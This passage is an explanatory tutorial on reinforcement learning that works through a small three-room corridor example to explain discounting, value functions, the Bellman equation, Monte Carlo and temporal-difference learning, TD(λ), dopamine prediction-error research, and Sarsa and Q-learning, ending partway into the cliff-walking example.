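# Policies, value functions and temporal-difference learning: how reward shapes what an AI system does

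## Setting up a task: states, actions, reward, policies and values

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores called rewards. The system acts and receives a reward, and a learning algorithm then changes the system so that actions with good results become more frequent. Nobody supplies the correct action, whereas in supervised learning people supply the correct answer for every training example. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models.

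Most of these methods learn a *policy* (a rule for what to do), a *value function* (a forecast of how much reward lies ahead), or both. Temporal-difference learning, the main way of learning values from experience, corrects a forecast by comparing it with a slightly later one. Before learning can start, somebody has to define the task, and their definition settles much of what will count as good behaviour.

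### The parts of a task

The standard format for a task is the Markov decision process, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning. It divides the world into an *agent*, which chooses, and an *environment*, which is everything else. At each time step the agent receives the current *state* and picks an *action*, and the environment returns a reward (always a single number) and a new state. *Transitions* are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action. They may come from a simulator or from the physical world, and the learning algorithm usually has no access to these probabilities and observes only the resulting states and rewards. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later.

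Suppose an agent starts in room 1 of a corridor with three rooms in a row. The action "on" moves it to the next room or, from room 3, out of the corridor for a reward of 1. Room 2 has a second action, "take", which gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the run.

| State | Action | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | on | 0 | room 2 |
| Room 2 | on | 0 | room 3 |
| Room 2 | take | 0.5 | end |
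| Room 3 | on | 1 | end |

An *episode* is one run of a task from start to end. A task with no natural end, such as controlling a chemical plant, is a *continuing task*.

"Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. The room number meets this condition here. If the agent were rewarded for leaving room 3 only on runs where it had switched on a lamp in room 1, the state would also have to record whether it had done so. A robot's camera image often fails the condition, because an image of a door could come from many places in a building. Designers then give the policy several recent observations, or use a network with some memory, instead of relying on a single image.

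The boundary between agent and environment is also a choice. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, including a robot's own motors. They also place the reward computation there, even if it runs on the same computer as the agent, because the reward defines the agent's task and "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This is a stipulation of the formalism, and whether an actual system can change its reward computation depends on how it is engineered.

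### Return, and what the discount factor does

The quantity to maximise is the *return*: the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards multiplied by powers of the discount factor. If R with a subscript stands for the reward at each step, the return from time t is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

An agent that starts in room 1 and always goes on collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, its return from room 1 is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. Its return is 0.9 from room 2 and 1 from room 3.

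In room 2, "take" returns 0.5 whatever the discount factor, because the reward is immediate. "On" returns γ, because the reward of 1 comes one step later. "On" is therefore better when γ is above 0.5, as at 0.9, and "take" is better when γ is below 0.5, as at 0.4. Two designers who agree on every reward in this corridor can still disagree about the best behaviour if they choose discount factors on either side of 0.5.

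Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, gives two reasons for using a discount factor. The first is to keep the return finite in tasks that never end. A reward of 1 at every step then adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. The second is to favour finishing sooner. At γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the shorter route is slightly better. The quantity 1 − γ can also be read as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. An agent in room 2 with γ = 0.4 then faces a 60 per cent chance of never collecting the 1, so a certain 0.5 is the sensible choice.

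Setting γ to 0 or 1 causes problems. At γ = 0 the agent is called myopic, because only the next reward counts. In Murphy's example of a small one-dimensional grid with a goal at one end, only the last step to the goal then has any value. At γ = 1 every action in the grid scores 1, including steps away from the goal, since the agent can always turn round and get there eventually. Neither setting gives any guidance in the middle of the grid, while γ = 0.9 favours the shortest path. Sutton and Barto pose a related puzzle about a robot in a maze that gets 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and does not improve. Escaping after ten steps gives the same return as escaping after ten thousand, so the designer has not expressed the wish for speed.

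A common remedy is to charge a small penalty for every step. That can change more than the speed. Subtract 0.5 from every reward in the corridor and keep γ at 0.9: going on from room 2 now returns −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.05, while "take" returns 0. The penalty was there to hurry the agent along, and it has made leaving early the best plan. (In a continuing task, subtracting a constant from every reward lowers all values equally and leaves their order alone. It matters here because an action can end the episode and so avoid the later charges.)

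### Policies and values

A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s. It can be a table in a small task, but in modern systems it is usually a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs the probability of each action.

Once there is a policy, there is a definite answer to how much return to expect from each state, and that answer is the value function, V. The *action value*, Q, is the return to expect after taking a given action in a state and following the policy from then on. The *advantage* is the difference between them:

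$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

The advantage of an action measures how much better it is than the policy's average in that state. If the advantages in a state are weighted by how often the policy takes each action, they average to zero.

The subscript π is easy to overlook. A state has no value by itself, only a value under some policy. Here is the corridor at γ = 0.9 under three policies that differ only in room 2:

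| Policy in room 2 | V(room 1) | V(room 2) | V(room 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "on" | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.63 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Always "take" | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 |

For the coin-tossing policy, Q in room 2 is 0.9 for "on" and 0.5 for "take", so the advantages are +0.2 and −0.2. Under the policy that always goes on, "on" has an advantage of 0, since its Q is the policy's average, and "take" has −0.4. Room 3 keeps its value of 1 even under the policy that never reaches it, because a room's value is defined by what would follow if the agent started there.

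Values also differ from rewards. In Sutton and Barto's example, an agent moves at random on a five-by-five grid with γ = 0.9 and receives a reward of −1 whenever it bumps into the edge. One special cell gives a reward of 10 and sends the agent to a spot near the edge. The cell's value is only 8.8 because bumps are likely to follow. Another special cell gives a reward of 5 but sends the agent somewhere safer, and its value is 5.3.

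### The Bellman equation

The values of neighbouring states constrain each other. From room 2 onwards, the coin-tossing agent either goes to room 3 or leaves, so the value of room 2 must follow from the rewards for those two moves and the value of room 3. The general form of this relation is the Bellman equation for V:

$$V_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl(r + \gamma V_\pi(s')\bigr)$$

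Here s′ is the next state, r is the reward received on the way there, and p is the probability of that next state and reward given the current state and action. In words, the value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the policy might choose and the ways the environment might respond.

In room 2, the coin gives "on" and "take" a probability of one half each. "On" contributes 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.45. "Take" contributes 0.5 × (0.5 + 0) = 0.25, because the episode then ends and no more reward follows. The value of room 2 is the sum, 0.7, as in the table. The value of room 1 is therefore 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

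The true value function is the only one that satisfies the equation in every state. If someone wrote 0.8 for room 2, the two sides would differ by 0.1, and the size and sign of that gap would show how to correct the guess. Temporal-difference learning estimates the gap from single observed steps and uses it to make the correction. The equation for the best possible policy replaces the average over the policy's actions with the maximum over actions. In room 2, that maximum is the larger of γ and 0.5.

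### What a system can learn

Training can produce a policy, a value function, both, or a *model of the environment*, which is a learned prediction of the next state and reward. Each stores different information and is used differently to choose an action. The value function entries are for the policy that always goes on, with γ = 0.9.

| What training produces | What it stores about room 2 | How an action comes out |
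|---|---|---|
| Policy | a probability for "on" and one for "take" | draw an action from the probabilities |
| V | 0.9 | only with knowledge of where each action leads |
| Q | 0.9 for "on", 0.5 for "take" | pick the action with the larger number |
| Policy and value function | the probabilities and the forecast | the policy picks; the forecast helps to train it |
| Model of the environment | "on" leads to room 3 and pays 0; "take" pays 0.5 and ends the run | calculate ahead and pick the best plan |

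The agent can't tell which of room 2's two actions earns 0.9 just from knowing that the room is worth 0.9. To choose with V alone, it has to know that "on" leads to room 3, look up the value there, and compare the result with the reward for "take". With Q, the agent can choose without knowing where each action leads, so methods that learn only values usually learn Q.

In a table this small, a good policy and good values contain nearly the same information, and you can get one from the other with a lookup. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) points out that the two are less closely linked when neural networks approximate them. A network can then rank the actions correctly while its value estimates are far off, or the reverse.

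*Model-based* methods learn a model of the environment and use it to choose actions. *Model-free* methods learn a policy or a value function directly from experience. They may need many interactions to find a good policy, which is more of a problem on a physical robot than in a simulator. A learned model lets the system learn more from each interaction, but errors in the model's predictions can lead to bad plans.

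Methods also differ in whether they learn about the policy that gathers the data (*on-policy*) or a different one (*off-policy*). If the agent tosses a coin in room 2 while it collects experience, an on-policy method estimates the room's value under the coin-tossing policy, 0.7. An off-policy method can use the same runs to estimate the room's value under a policy of always going on, 0.9. The data for off-policy learning can come from an older version of the policy, or from people demonstrating the task. This distinction is independent of what the system stores. For example, Murphy lists Sarsa and Q-learning as methods that both learn Q, the first on-policy and the second off-policy.

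### Text generation as a task of this kind

Language models fit the same format. A language model produces text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the correspondence explicit. The state is the prompt together with the text so far, and the action is the next token. The transition simply adds that token to the text. The language model is the policy, because it outputs a probability for every possible next token. An episode is one complete response.

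(The vocabulary is unfortunate here. A language model in this role is a policy, and training it by reward is usually model-free, because nothing in the procedure learns to predict an environment.)

The reward is typically 0 for every token but the last, which receives a single score for the whole response, for example 1 if a mathematical answer is correct. Yang and colleagues note that γ is commonly 1, since responses have finite length. The return is then the undiscounted sum of the rewards, so a correct answer of fifty tokens has the same return as one of five thousand, unless the designers include length in the reward.

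Values also have the same meaning here. Suppose the model has written half a proof and would finish it correctly 30 per cent of the time. The value of that half-written text is 0.3. If the next token commits the proof to a line of argument that succeeds half the time, that token's action value is 0.5 and its advantage is 0.2. There are far too many possible texts to list their values in a table, so a training method has to estimate the values or do without them.

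The only randomness in this set-up comes from the model's choice of tokens, but in a conversation the next state also depends on what the user types.

### What a reward function is

The reward function is the part of the task that assigns rewards. The designers fix it before training, either by writing a rule or by training another network to give scores, and the learning algorithm uses the rewards to change the policy. Sutton and Barto advise using the reward function to specify what the agent should achieve, not how. For example, a chess program should get a reward only for winning, because one rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and lose the game.

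Textbooks often write that the agent "seeks to maximize" reward. This is a fine description of the training problem, since the algorithm compares policies by their return, but it does not imply that the trained system wants reward. The best policy for the corridor at γ = 0.9 consists of three entries, "on", "on" and "on", and contains no reward. The same policy would be best if leaving room 3 gave a reward of 10, or if "take" gave 0.2. Researchers disagree about whether large trained networks come to represent reward and pursue it, and the definitions do not settle the question.

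The field's founding assumption, the *reward hypothesis*, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that for some tasks no reward that depends only on the current state and action makes exactly the acceptable policies optimal. In one of their examples, the agent must choose a different action in each of two states, and any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal.

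The proof of this limit covers only rewards that use the same states as the environment's own transitions, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) observes. A designer can let the reward depend on more of the past, much as the lamp had to be included in the state of the corridor. Murphy describes an example from the video game Minecraft, where the goal might be to shear a sheep for its wool. No single frame reliably shows whether that has happened, so a training system called MineDojo uses a reward that scores a run of recent frames against the written goal.

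## Estimating values: Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning

The corridor's values were easy to calculate from its table of transitions and rewards. Without such a table, a system has to estimate values from experience. In the simplest version of this problem, which textbooks call *prediction*, the policy is fixed and the system only has to estimate how good it is. The two basic methods differ in how long the system waits before correcting an estimate.

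### The two updates

A *Monte Carlo* method waits until the episode is over. It then works out the return that followed each state and moves that state's estimate towards it:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\bigl[G_t - V(S_t)\bigr]$$

Sₜ is the state at time t, V is the current estimate of its value, and G is the return that followed. The arrow means the right-hand side replaces the old estimate. The *step size* α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward G. At 1 the latest return replaces the old estimate, and at 0.5 the estimate moves halfway.

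A *temporal-difference* (TD) method waits for only one step. Sutton and Barto give the simplest one, TD(0), in *Temporal-Difference Learning*, another chapter of their textbook:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\bigl[R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\bigr]$$

R is the reward for the step, γ is the discount factor, and V of the next state is the system's current estimate of that state's value, or 0 if the step ends the episode. The quantity in the square brackets is the *TD error*, δ. It is a one-step sample of the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, so it averages to zero in every state once the estimates are right.

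TD differs from Monte Carlo only in its target, which replaces the observed return with one observed reward and an estimate of everything after it. Updating one estimate towards a target that contains another is called *bootstrapping*. Dynamic programming, an older family of methods, also bootstraps, but it averages over all possible next states and so requires their probabilities. TD uses only the next state that occurred.

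### Three episodes in the corridor

This example uses the policy that always goes on, with γ = 0.9, a step size of 0.5 and all estimates starting at 0. After the first episode, Monte Carlo moves each estimate halfway to the room's return. The returns are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, as before, so the new estimates are 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5.

TD(0) learns much less from the same episode. On the step from room 1 to room 2, the reward and the estimate for room 2 are both 0, so the TD error is 0 and nothing changes. The same happens on the step to room 3. Only the step out of room 3 produces a nonzero TD error. The reward is 1 and the estimate for room 3 was 0, so that estimate rises to 0.5.

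In the second episode, the step from room 2 to room 3 has a TD error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so room 2's value rises to 0.225. Room 1's value is still 0, because it was updated one step earlier, when room 2's value was 0. It first rises in the third episode, to half of 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.10.

| Episodes seen | Monte Carlo (rooms 1, 2, 3) | TD(0) (rooms 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.405, 0.45, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
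| 2 | 0.61, 0.675, 0.75 | 0, 0.225, 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.71, 0.79, 0.875 | 0.10, 0.45, 0.875 |
| True values | 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0.81, 0.9, 1 |

With TD, the reward's effect on the estimates moves back one room per episode. TD therefore needs five episodes to bring room 1's estimate to 0.405, which Monte Carlo reached in one. In a corridor of thirty rooms, room 1's estimate would not change until the thirtieth episode.

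The corridor under this policy is unusually favourable to Monte Carlo. Nothing in it is random, so a single return is already the exact value. The corridor is also short, and Monte Carlo has to store the whole episode and can't learn anything until the end. This is a handicap in long episodes and rules the method out in a continuing task. Sutton and Barto's example is a driver who expects a 30-minute trip home. After 25 minutes he is stuck in a traffic jam and expects to need another 25. A TD method can already start raising the original estimate from 30 minutes towards 50, while a Monte Carlo method has to wait until he gets home.

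### When an estimate is a better target than the outcome

TD can also make better use of the same data, even though it learns from an estimate of the next state's value rather than from the actual return. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) illustrates this with a board game. A player reaches a position she has never seen. The game then moves to a position that she knows from long experience is lost nine times out of ten, but this time she wins.

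Monte Carlo rates the new position highly because the game ended in a win, while TD gives it about a 10 per cent chance of winning because it led to the bad position. TD's estimate is the sensible one, provided that the record of the bad position is accurate, because the win came from luck later in the game. The bad position's estimate averages out that luck over many earlier games, whereas the single outcome includes all of it.

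Sutton and Barto have a smaller example that allows an exact comparison. Suppose someone has observed eight episodes of an unknown process with two states, A and B, and no discounting:

- one episode starts in A, moves to B with a reward of 0, and ends with a reward of 0;
- six episodes start in B and end at once with a reward of 1;
- one episode starts in B and ends at once with a reward of 0.

In *batch* training, each method processes these eight episodes repeatedly, with a small step size, until its estimates stop changing. Both methods give B the value 3/4, because six of the eight visits to B ended with a 1. Monte Carlo gives A the value 0, because the only return seen from A was 0. TD gives A the value 3/4. Its estimates settle only when the updates for each state add up to zero, and A's single recorded step has a reward of 0 and leads to B, so A's estimate must equal B's.

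Each answer is best by a different measure. Monte Carlo minimises the squared difference between the estimates and the returns in the data, and its error for A is zero. TD(0) gives the values that would be exactly right if the process matched the maximum-likelihood model, the one under which the data are most probable. In that model, A always leads to B, and B gives a reward of 1 three times in four. TD(0) converges to the model's values without building the model or storing transition probabilities.

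Which answer is better for future episodes depends on whether B is the same state however the process got there. If it is, the one 0 after A was bad luck, which also occurred in one of the seven episodes that started in B, and 3/4 is the better forecast. If arriving from A changes the reward that follows B, then 3/4 is wrong and more passes over the data won't correct it. Sutton describes this failure in the board game, supposing that the bad position usually leads to a loss but always leads to a win when the new position came before it. TD then has no advantage over learning from outcomes and may do worse. The same problem would arise in the corridor with a lamp in room 1 if the state left out the lamp. Room 3 would get one blended value, which TD would pass back to room 2. Monte Carlo suffers less because it never uses one state's estimate to correct another's.

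### Bias and variance

This is usually called the bias-variance tradeoff. *Bias* is how far a target's average is from the true value, and *variance* is how much the target varies from one episode to the next.

If the agent tosses a coin in room 2, the true value of room 1 is 0.63. The return from room 1 is either 0.81 or 0.45, depending on the coin. These average to 0.63, so the Monte Carlo target has no bias, but every return is off by 0.18. The TD target for room 1 is 0 + 0.9 × V(room 2). It doesn't vary with the coin, because room 1 always leads to room 2 and the agent tosses the coin only after getting there. If the estimate for room 2 is correct at 0.7, the target is 0.63 every time. If the estimate is still at its starting value of 0, the target is 0 every time, which is too low by 0.63.

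So TD starts with a large bias that shrinks as the later estimates improve, while Monte Carlo has a variance that never shrinks. The variance of a return grows with the number of random events between the state and the end of the episode. The corridor has one coin toss, but a long game may have hundreds of chance events and choices, most of which have little to do with the position being judged.

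### TD(λ) and eligibility traces

A system need not choose one extreme. Sutton introduced a family of methods, TD(λ), in which a number λ between 0 and 1 moves the method from TD(0) to Monte Carlo. Each state carries an *eligibility trace*, written e, which records how recently and how often the agent has visited it. At every step all the traces fade and the current state's trace goes up by 1. Then every state, and not only the latest one, receives a share of the TD error. With discounting and one table entry per state, the rules are

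$$e(s) \leftarrow \gamma\lambda\, e(s) + \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s = S_t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta_t\, e(s)$$

In the first episode of the corridor the only non-zero TD error is the 1 on leaving room 3. At that moment room 3 has a trace of 1, room 2 has 0.9λ, and room 1 has 0.9λ squared, since its trace has faded twice. Multiply by the step size of 0.5 and the estimates after one episode are:

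| λ | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

The top row is TD(0) and the bottom row is Monte Carlo. With λ at 0.5, the reward changes room 1's value estimate in the first episode, but by less than it does under Monte Carlo.

A little algebra shows why λ = 1 gives back Monte Carlo. If the estimates stay fixed until the episode ends, then the total correction to the state at time t is α times

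$$\delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

At λ = 1, each later estimate appears twice in this sum, once with a plus sign as the next state's value and once with a minus sign as the current state's. They all cancel, and what remains is the return minus the first estimate, the Monte Carlo error. With a smaller λ they cancel only in part, so the correction leans more on the estimates and less on distant rewards. (Generalized advantage estimation, a method for training policies, uses this same sum to judge actions.)

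TD(λ) can also be read as a weighted average of targets. The first target uses one real reward and then an estimate, the second uses two real rewards before the estimate, and so on up to the full return. The first target has weight 1 − λ, each further reward multiplies the weight by λ, and the full return gets the remaining weight.

The traces also save memory. Sutton proved that when predictions are weighted sums of features, TD(1) makes the same changes over a sequence as the Widrow-Hoff rule, a standard supervised method that, like Monte Carlo, compares every prediction with the final outcome. The supervised method has to store all its observations until the outcome arrives, while TD(1) keeps only a running sum. In many cases, this cuts memory and peak computation to about 1/M of what the supervised method needs, where M is the maximum length of a sequence.

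### Sutton's random walks

To see which setting of λ predicts best, Sutton used a very simple random process. Seven states, A to G, lie in a row. A walk starts in the middle, at D, and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches A, where the outcome is 0, or G, where it is 1. The right prediction for a state is the chance of ending at G from there, which rises in equal steps from 1/6 at B to 5/6 at F. Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and compared seven values of λ from 0 to 1. For each value, he measured the root mean squared error, a typical distance between the learned predictions and the true chances.

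In his first experiment he presented each training set repeatedly until the predictions settled. The error was lowest at λ = 0 and highest at λ = 1, the supervised method, even though that method is known to minimise the error on the training data. The reason is the same as in the batch example with A and B. Ten walks are a small sample, and fitting their outcomes as closely as possible also fits their random variation.

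In the second experiment, each method saw its ten walks only once and updated after every walk, with all predictions starting at 0.5. Sutton tried a range of step sizes. λ = 1 again gave the worst estimates, but this time the best λ was about 0.3. TD(0) was no longer the best for the same reason as in the corridor example. If a walk goes from D through E and F to G, one pass of TD(0) changes only the prediction for F. Repeated presentations hide this weakness because the effect of the outcome moves back one step each time. Working through each walk from end to beginning would also fix it, but the method could then no longer learn during the walk.

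The experiments are good evidence that learning from later predictions can beat learning from outcomes, even on a simple problem. They are weaker evidence of how much it helps elsewhere, because the random walk satisfies the Markov condition perfectly and each state has its own adjustable number, both of which suit TD. Sutton had no general proof that TD learns faster from limited data. Sutton and Barto's textbook still lists the question as open, but reports that TD has usually been faster in practice on tasks with randomness.

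### Proofs of convergence

It isn't obvious that bootstrapping should arrive at the right answer, since errors in one estimate feed into the next. Before 1988 nobody had proved that any TD method would. Sutton proved it for TD(0) under these conditions:

- the next state depends only on the current one, and every run eventually ends;
- each prediction is a weighted sum of the state's features, and the feature lists of the different states are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others;
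- the step size is small enough, and the weights change only after each complete sequence.

The *expected* predictions then converge to the true values from any starting point. The second condition, linear independence, is restrictive because it requires at least as many weights as states, so that every state can have any value regardless of the rest. A table meets this condition, but the networks people use on large problems do not, because they have far fewer weights than states.

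The word "expected" matters too, because with a constant step size the estimates themselves never stop moving. When the agent tosses a coin in room 2 and α is 0.5, the estimate for room 2 ends up below 0.7 after every "take" and above 0.7 after every "on", however many episodes it has seen. For the estimates to settle, the step size has to shrink slowly enough that the steps add up to infinity, but fast enough that their squares add up to a finite number. A step size of 1/n on the nth visit to a state meets both conditions. With step sizes like these, a fixed policy and a table of values, TD(0) converges to the true values with probability 1, as long as the agent keeps visiting every state.

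Sutton proved a separate theorem for batch training. If the feature lists are linearly independent and the step size is small, repeated passes of TD(0) over any finite training set converge to the values of the maximum-likelihood model. This is why batch TD(0) gives state A a value of 3/4.

Some later proofs also cover value estimates that are weighted sums of features the states share. None of these proofs automatically applies to neural networks or to data from another policy, and some combinations of the two make the estimates grow without limit.

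### Samuel's checkers player and Holland's bucket brigade

The earliest use of the idea that Sutton knew of was Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program. The program scored each position with an adjustable formula, and changed the formula to move a position's score closer to the score of the next position. It usually calculated the later score by searching some moves ahead, which made that score a better guide than the formula alone.

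A gap in Samuel's method shows what the reward does in TD learning. His program never tied the last position of a game to a win or a loss. It only required successive scores to agree, and a formula that gives every position the same score meets that requirement perfectly but is useless for choosing moves. Samuel tried to prevent this by including a fixed term for the number of pieces each side had, but the adjustable terms could cancel it out. The program did get worse during long sessions of self-play, and Samuel found that setting its largest weight back to zero made it start improving again. He thought it had been stuck in a local optimum. Sutton suggests that it may instead have drifted towards scores that hardly changed from move to move and had little to do with winning. The program still became good enough to rival human masters.

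John Holland's *bucket brigade* (1986), which Sutton cites, passes credit through a chain of rules. The rules bid for the right to act, and each rule's bid depends on its strength. A winning rule gives up its bid and receives the bids of any rules it triggers next. The last rule in a useful chain receives a reward from the environment, and over many runs that reward moves back from rule to rule, much as the 1 moved back through the corridor. The main difference is that the bucket brigade credits the rules that triggered the next one, whereas TD credits whatever came earlier in time, whether or not it caused what followed.

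### Dopamine

In 1997 the neuroscientists Schultz, Dayan and Montague proposed that dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal a TD error. In the macaque experiments described in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026), 55 to 80 per cent of the recorded neurons fired more at an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one, fired less when an expected reward failed to come, and did not react to a fully expected reward. Other laboratories have replicated this pattern many times, but have also found dopamine neurons that respond to movement, threats or novelty. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward* describes the main rival accounts, in which dopamine sets the speed of learning, tracks novelty, or prompts the animal to look back for the cause of an important event. Recent results on the last of these models, known as ANCCR, are mixed.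 Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, found that giving mice extra rewards weakened the dopamine response to the original cue only if the extra rewards came without a cue of their own. That fits a TD model with a suitable description of the time between trials and conflicts with ANCCR, though *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* objects that the mice may have treated the two cues as one. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that mice learned a cue after about 9 pairings when trials were ten minutes apart, against 94 when they were one minute apart. ANCCR explains this scaling, but standard TD models, which treat the learning rate as a free parameter, do not predict it. Mesa (2026),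 in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reported that stimulating one type of neuron in the mouse striatum makes dopamine neurons fire a burst and then fall quiet, roughly the subtraction that a TD error needs. One of ANCCR's developers replied that this does not "totally rule out" his model. The dispute is still open, but the case for a TD error is now strongest for the pathway from the midbrain to the ventral striatum, and much weaker for dopamine neurons as a whole.

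## Choosing actions from value estimates: Sarsa and Q-learning

Learning accurate values for a fixed policy does not change how the agent behaves. To improve, the agent has to estimate Q, usually pick the action with the highest estimate, and keep correcting the estimates as its behaviour changes. Textbooks call the problem of improving the policy *control*. An agent acts *greedily* when it always picks the action with the highest estimate.

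A purely greedy agent can keep choosing the worse action. Suppose every Q in the corridor starts at 0, with γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.5, and the agent happens to choose "take" on its first visit to room 2. It receives a reward of 0.5, and its estimate for "take" rises to 0.25. The estimate for "on" is still 0, so the agent chooses "take" in every later episode. Its estimate for "take" approaches the correct value of 0.5, but it never tries "on" and so never learns that "on" is worth 0.9.

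The usual remedy is to act at random some of the time. An *ε-greedy* policy picks a random action with probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the policy chooses the action with the lower estimate 5 per cent of the time, because half of the random picks are the greedy action.

### Two updates that differ in one term

Sarsa and Q-learning are the two basic TD algorithms for control. Both correct one entry of Q after every step. Sarsa, the on-policy algorithm, uses

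$$Q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t) + \alpha\,\bigl[R_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q(S_{t+1},A_{t+1}) - Q(S_t,A_t)\bigr]$$

Q-learning, the off-policy algorithm, uses the same rule, except that the term multiplied by γ is

$$\max_a Q(S_{t+1},a)$$

Sarsa and Q-learning differ only in how they estimate the value of the next state. Sarsa uses the Q of the action the agent chooses next. Its name comes from the data used in one update: state, action, reward, state, action. Q-learning uses the largest Q of any action in the next state, whether or not the agent chooses that action.

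In the corridor, suppose the estimates for room 2 have reached 0.9 for "on" and 0.5 for "take". When the agent moves from room 1 to room 2, Q-learning's target is always 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Sarsa's target is 0.81 if the agent then chooses "on", and 0.45 if a random pick makes it choose "take". With ε = 0.1, Sarsa's targets average 0.95 × 0.81 + 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.792. Both numbers are correct, but for different policies, since room 1 is worth 0.81 to an agent that always goes on and 0.792 to one that chooses at random a tenth of the time.

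A variant, Expected Sarsa, replaces the value of the sampled next action with the average value of the actions the policy might choose. Its target for room 1 is 0.792 every time, so the random choice of next action no longer adds variance. If it learns about the greedy policy, the average equals the maximum, and Expected Sarsa becomes Q-learning.

Learning during the episode is especially useful for control. Sutton and Barto show this with a grid in which a crosswind pushes the agent upwards in the middle columns, and every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. Some policies on this grid never reach the goal, and a Monte Carlo method could get stuck on one because it updates its estimates only after an episode ends. Sarsa lowers its estimates for the useless actions during the episode and soon switches to others. By 8,000 steps, its greedy policy had long been taking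 the shortest possible path of 15 steps, but continued random moves kept the average episode at about 17.

### When Q-learning converges

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in his 1989 doctoral thesis. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that its estimates converge with probability 1 to the *optimal action values*, the Q of the best possible policy. The proof needs these conditions:

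- the task is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and its rewards are bounded;
- γ is below 1, or every run is bound to end;
- a look-up table holds a separate estimate for each state and action;
- the step sizes shrink at the rate that TD(0) also requires;
- the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

The last condition is the most important. Watkins and Dayan concede that it is strong, but argue that when rewards and transitions are random, no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker condition. Any finite number of tries could give misleading results by chance.

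An ε-greedy agent meets the condition in the corridor. In a longer task, the agent still meets it and the theorem still applies, but learning may take too long to be practical. For example, if a corridor has ten rooms with a "take" action in each of the first nine, and the agent's estimates currently favour "take" in all of them, then with ε = 0.1 it reaches the last room with probability 0.05 to the ninth power, or about two runs in a trillion.

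The proof turns the agent's history into a card game. Each card records one step's state, action, reward, next state and step size. The latest card is on top of the deck, and the bottom card holds the initial estimates. To play an action in some state, a player discards cards from the top until one matches that state and action, then tosses a coin that comes up heads with a probability equal to the card's step size. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state and continues with only the cards beneath it. On tails, the player discards the card and keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the initial estimate, and the game ends.

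This coin's probabilities match the weights in the update rule, which are α for the new target and 1 − α for the old estimate. Watkins and Dayan showed that Q-learning's estimates after n steps are exactly the optimal values of the game with n cards. As the deck grows, the game's transition probabilities and average rewards approach those of the real task, so the estimates approach the real task's optimal values.

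The cards need not come from one continuous run, and the proof does not depend on who chose the actions, so Q-learning can learn from scattered records or from someone else's behaviour. If the agent keeps reusing the same cards, however, its estimates converge to the best values for the sample it has seen, much as in batch TD.

Singh and colleagues explain that a convergence proof for an on-policy method such as Sarsa has to specify the exploration in more detail, since the updates depend heavily on the actions taken. Sarsa converges to the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its policy also becomes greedy in the limit, for example with ε equal to 1/t at step t. If ε stays at 0.1, Sarsa's values continue to reflect the reward lost to random moves, and this can change which action looks best.

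### Cliff walking

Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking example shows how much the choice between Sarsa and Q-learning can matter. The agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid 12 cells wide and 4 high, and the goal is in the bottom right corner. The ten cells between them are a cliff. Every step gives a reward of −1, except that stepping into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. There is no discounting, and both algorithms explore with ε = 0.1.

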